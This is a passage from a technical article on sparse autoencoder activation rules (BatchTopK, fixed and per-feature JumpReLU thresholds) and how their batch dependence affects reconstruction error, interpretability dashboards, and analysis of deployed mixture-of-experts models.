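$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_B\big[\min\{f_i(x; B) : f_i(x; B) > 0\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_B[c(B)]$$

The minimum covers every feature and every input in the batch. After training, the activation is

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} a_i(x) & \text{if } a_i(x) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

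and $B$ no longer appears in the formula.

In the earlier example, the batch of A and B had a cutoff of 1.0 and the batch of A and C had a cutoff of 3.0, so $\theta$ is 2.0. Input A, with pre-activations of 5.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.3, now keeps features 1 and 2 regardless of the other inputs in the batch or the text that follows A in the same prompt. B has no active features, because its largest pre-activation is 1.0, and C keeps all four. The two batches have eight active features in total, as they did under BatchTopK, but two are now in the first batch and six in the second.

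A researcher can estimate the threshold after training, with the SAE's weights frozen, or keep a running average during training. In the code by Stevens, each training batch updates the threshold by

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - m)\,\theta + m\,c(B),$$

where $m$ is the weight of the newest batch. A running average gradually forgets the cutoffs from early in training, when the SAE's weights were different. But if $m$ is large, it forgets almost everything except the last batch. Suppose that the cutoffs alternate between 1.0 and 3.0 for a long time and training then stops:

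| Weight of the newest batch | Last cutoff | Stored threshold | A's active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.05 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.82 | 1 |

In the last two rows, A's features are the same in every later batch but depend on which batch came last in training. Stevens's code calls $m$ the momentum, but other software often uses "momentum" for the weight of the old average. The Kempner Institute's library defaults to a momentum of 0.9, which would be sensible only in the second sense, so copying the number from one program to another could produce a bad threshold.

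### A threshold for each feature

One threshold for all features suits some of them badly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it can be too high for some features and too low for others in the same SAE. JumpReLU SAEs avoid this by learning a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature during training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced them and had to solve a technical problem first. Moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for nearly every input, so the ordinary gradient with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero and training can't adjust it. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, however, and its derivative is

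$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i(x) \mid a_i(x) = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $I_i(x)$ measures how much worse the reconstruction gets if the feature switches off on an input at the threshold, $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature, and $p_i$ is again the density of the feature's pre-activations. Training therefore pushes each threshold towards the point where the benefit of keeping an activation equals the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the derivative from the inputs in the batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. The batch influences how the threshold moves during training, as it does every weight, but for a given set of weights the input alone determines which features are on.

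A JumpReLU SAE is thus independent of the batch from the start and needs no conversion, but its training has a drawback. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original method takes about 2 billion tokens, and that the number of active features hardly falls for the first billion or so, which makes the run look broken. The BatchTopK SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* took 1 billion tokens, and Levinson trained one on 100 million. The two types are close in quality. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the model's vectors better than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels. Its reconstructions also did less damage to the model's predictions when they replaced the original vectors, but only at k = 16.

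Another option is to train with BatchTopK and fit a threshold for each feature afterwards. Levinson chose each threshold so that its feature would be active as often as under BatchTopK. This keeps the activation densities on a dashboard almost unchanged, although the set of inputs that activate each feature changes. It also preserves any error that the batches introduced into those densities.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a different rule, $\text{ReLU}(a_i(x) - \gamma_i)$, which subtracts the threshold from every activation it keeps. With $\gamma_i = 2.0$ for all features, A's activations would be 3.0 and 0.2 instead of 5.0 and 2.2. This rule is also independent of the batch, but its histograms and maximum activations are on a different scale from JumpReLU's.

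The paper estimates the threshold $\gamma_i$ for each feature by averaging the smallest positive activation from each batch. If the software takes that minimum separately for each feature, the threshold can be too high for rare features. Suppose a feature is active once in each of three batches, at 3, 5 and 7. Each value is the smallest in its batch, so the threshold becomes 5, and the feature would no longer respond to the input where it reached 3. This would be hard to detect from the average number of active features, because rare features contribute so little to it.

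### How libraries apply the threshold, and how it gets lost

SAELens, Decode Research's library, converts a BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE when the user saves it for inference, so it works the same way on any batch size. It does the same for Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, a variant trained to reconstruct its input with nested dictionaries of increasing size. Overcomplete, the Kempner Institute's library, keeps the same SAE object and switches from the batch rule to the stored threshold when the user puts it in evaluation mode.

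The SAELens design is safer because the saved SAE contains no batch rule that someone could run by accident, but this protects only researchers who use the saved version. In the SAELens example, the training run returns an SAE, and a separate command saves it for inference. A script that builds a dashboard directly from the returned SAE may still apply BatchTopK.

Researchers have to remember to switch from training mode to evaluation mode. Stevens's code updates the stored threshold on every batch in training mode, and with $m = 0.1$ the old value has less than a tenth of the weight after 22 batches. A researcher who mistakenly runs 22 batches of program code in training mode and then switches to evaluation mode will be using a threshold fitted almost entirely to program code.

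The threshold can also be missing from the saved file, for instance if a script exported only the encoder and decoder matrices. In Stevens's code it then stays at zero and the SAE falls back to ReLU, which would give A, B and C four active features each instead of an average of two. PyTorch normally reports an error when an expected entry is missing, but users can turn that check off, and many do when they load weights from another project. Raising an error whenever the threshold is zero would be better than continuing with ReLU.

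*BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, the model card for an SAE with 4,096 features trained on a model of brain scans, describes one way to prevent this. The developers included the threshold in the downloadable file because, without it, the cutoff would be "a property of whichever batch" the encoder received, and a rerun on new data in different batches would not reproduce the SAE's activations from training. They computed the threshold by treating all 499,000 training tokens as a single batch, so the average number of active features on that data is exactly k.

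The file also contains the mean and scale that the developers used to normalize the model's vectors. Keeping these fixed matters as much as keeping the threshold fixed. If a user recomputed them for every new batch, the encoder's input would again depend on the other inputs, even with a fixed threshold. To check whether the dependence is gone after any such conversion, a user can run a few inputs alone and in mixed batches and compare their activations.

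### What the switch does to reconstruction

Replacing the batch rule with a threshold seems to improve reconstruction slightly. Elimadi measured this on two versions of GPT-2 Small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). One version was given further ordinary training, and the other was given adversarial training, which makes a model more robust to small, harmful changes in its input. For each version, Elimadi trained three BatchTopK SAEs with 12,288 features and k = 32, and averaged the cutoffs over held-out batches to get the thresholds.

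| Model and training run | Squared error with BatchTopK | Squared error with a fixed threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, run 1 | 1.1624 | 1.1546 | 0.785 |
| Standard, run 2 | 1.1579 | 1.1511 | 0.783 |
| Standard, run 3 | 1.1601 | 1.1526 | 0.787 |
| Robust, run 1 | 1.1301 | 1.1262 | 0.741 |
| Robust, run 2 | 1.1295 | 1.1265 | 0.742 |
| Robust, run 3 | 1.1284 | 1.1254 | 0.743 |

The error fell by 0.3% to 0.7% in all six SAEs. The 2024 paper that proposed BatchTopK also reported a small improvement, which it attributed to the batch rule in effect using a noisier version of the same threshold.

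The example with A, B and C shows why noise in the cutoff increases the error. If the features' directions are orthogonal unit vectors, keeping an activation of $v$ reduces the squared error by $v^2$. BatchTopK keeps 5.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 1.0 in the first batch and 6.0, 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0 in the second, which reduces the error by 118.3 in total. The fixed threshold also keeps eight activations, but it drops the 1.2 and the 1.0 in the quiet batch and keeps A's 2.2 and C's 2.5 in the busy one, which reduces the error by 126.9. For a given total number of active features, a single threshold always keeps the largest activations in the whole dataset, while BatchTopK keeps some small ones in quiet batches and discards larger ones in busy batches.

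The other published comparison is less direct. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) compares a constant threshold with per-token TopK on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, both with an average of 64 active features. The threshold increased explained variance by 0.0013 for the SAE trained with BatchTopK, but reduced it from 0.8577 to 0.8511 for one trained with TopK. Balagansky and colleagues did not consider the differences significant, though the TopK SAE's unexplained variance grew by almost 5%.

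A TopK SAE probably does worse with a threshold because it was trained with exactly k active features per token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which builds new SAEs by imitating existing ones, notes that a TopK SAE with a threshold matches the original's average number of active features "but not token by token". TopK doesn't depend on the batch, so it doesn't need to be converted for that reason. A BatchTopK SAE is trained with varying numbers of active features per token, and switching it to a threshold doesn't measurably worsen reconstruction.

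### What the threshold does not hold constant

A fixed threshold loses BatchTopK's guarantee of an average of k active features in every batch. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, SAEs trained with k = 20 on one layer of an image model averaged between 19.4 and 22.9 active features with the threshold in place, and the SAE with the most features had the highest average. The number for a single text can differ much more from k. This is mostly an advantage, since a dense page of code can now use more features than a page of small talk even if it is the only text in the batch. But a program that reserves space for exactly $n \times k$ activations per batch will run out of room when a batch has more.

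A more serious difficulty is that the threshold is specific to the data it was fitted on. In Elimadi's experiment, training runs on the same model gave thresholds within 0.004 of each other, but the two models' thresholds differed by about 0.04, even though both models were versions of GPT-2 Small and their SAEs were trained on the same text. Other kinds of text could produce larger differences. Suppose a threshold of 2.0 was fitted on web pages, and pre-activations on legal documents are 10% larger overall. Using 2.0 on the legal documents is then like using 1.82 on web pages. With the earlier guess of 20 pre-activations per unit near the cutoff, each token gains between three and four active features, all of them weak. BatchTopK would have adjusted to the new scale automatically.

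Refitting the threshold for each corpus would restore the average of k, but activations would then depend on the corpus, much as they originally depended on the batch. A feature could be on for a sentence in one corpus and off for the same sentence in another, so examples from the two could not be ranked together. Elimadi's SAEs avoid part of this problem by rescaling every token's vector to the same length before encoding. This removes differences that come only from vector length and requires no information about other tokens.

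Dashboards made before and after the threshold changes are not comparable. Suppose that the share of inputs on which a weak feature's pre-activation exceeds the threshold falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.4 the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.1 then lowers the feature's activation density by 22%, while a strong feature's density hardly changes. Someone who compares the two dashboards without knowing about the change might conclude that the model now uses the weak concept less often.

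Comparisons between models have the same weakness. With BatchTopK, the error in Elimadi's first run was 0.0323 lower for the robust model than for the standard one. Using the fixed threshold for the standard model and BatchTopK for the robust one would reduce that difference to 0.0245, about a quarter less. Elimadi also counted the features active when the model works out who receives something in a sentence, using each SAE's own threshold, and found 1,612 for the standard model and 1,196 for the robust one. Applying the standard model's higher threshold to both could only have lowered the robust model's count.

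A dashboard should therefore state its threshold and the corpus used to set it. Researchers who expect to change the threshold can also save every pre-activation above a somewhat lower level, such as 1.5 for a threshold of 2.0. They could then rebuild the dashboard for any threshold above 1.5 without running the model again. With the same guess of 20 per unit, this adds about ten stored numbers per token.

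Batch invariance also doesn't make weak activations robust to rewording. Huang and colleagues repeated their paraphrase test on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, whose activation rule doesn't depend on the batch. Rewording a text switched off 61.8% of the active features closest to their thresholds, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above. A weak feature that is on for one sentence may be off for another with the same meaning, even though each result is reproducible.

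### When the deployed model depends on its batch

If a company serves a model with limited expert capacity, or with routing that shares experts across a batch, users get answers that depend on other users' requests. A researcher who removes this dependence before measuring anything is describing a different system from the one people use. The features on the dashboard might be accurate for the modified system and wrong for the deployed one.

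This objection doesn't apply to a fixed threshold in the SAE. The SAE only measures the deployed model's activations, and the model computes the same vectors whether or not anyone analyses them. A fixed threshold matters even more if the operator runs an SAE in deployment, for example to watch for a feature associated with fraud. Under BatchTopK, someone else's request in the same batch could raise the cutoff, which would zero the feature and suppress the warning.

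The objection can be strong against changes to the model itself, depending on how much the activations depend on the batch. If rounding is the only source of that dependence, the laboratory and deployed versions have nearly the same activations on a fixed text. The difference can be larger when experts fill up, because a token can then lose an expert's whole contribution.

One option is to treat the batch as part of the input and record it, so that the activation is $f_i(x; B)$ for the batch $B$ that actually occurred. For investigating a single incident, such as a harmful answer that a user received on a particular day, this is the only measurement of what the model did. The operator must store the exact software settings, the order of the prompts in the batch, and the prompts themselves, which raises privacy problems because they include other users' prompts. Servers also add and remove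 requests while they generate text, so an answer of 1,000 tokens may involve hundreds of different batches. The recorded activations are also of little use for a dashboard, because a list of top examples would rank combinations of a text and a batch, and no reader could tell whether an example came first because of its content or because of the other prompts in its batch.

The alternative is to run each input in many batches with randomly chosen other inputs and report the distribution of its activations. This describes typical use and shows which activations are unstable. Reporting how often a feature is on and how strong it is when on is more informative than reporting its average activation, which can be misleading. Suppose a feature's activation is 6 when a token gets its usual expert and 0 when that expert is full, which happens in one batch out of ten. The average is 5.4, a value that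 never occurs, and the input would rank below one with a steady 5.5.

Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. If the expert is full in only 1% of batches, 20 draws will miss the problem 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300. For a dashboard based on 4.7 million tokens, 300 draws means processing 1.4 billion tokens. The companions must also resemble real traffic, which changes with the time of day and which outside researchers usually can't observe. This approach works worst for attribution graphs, because an average of graphs with different nodes doesn't trace any single computation.

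Both options still require a batch-invariant measurement, because a researcher testing whether two texts affect a feature differently has to hold everything else constant, including the batch. A practical compromise is to build the dashboard from a batch-invariant version of the model, then run a sample of the dashboard's examples in realistic batches and publish how much the activations change.

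The choice of batch-invariant version also matters. With Opportunistic Expert Activation, running each prompt alone would remove the influence of the other prompts in the batch, but it would also remove the borrowed experts, leaving a much weaker model than the one users get. The model's ordinary routing, which gives every token its full eight experts, is also batch-invariant apart from rounding, and its accuracy is close to the deployed system's. However, individual tokens may go to different experts in the two systems, so the comparison on realistic batches is still necessary.
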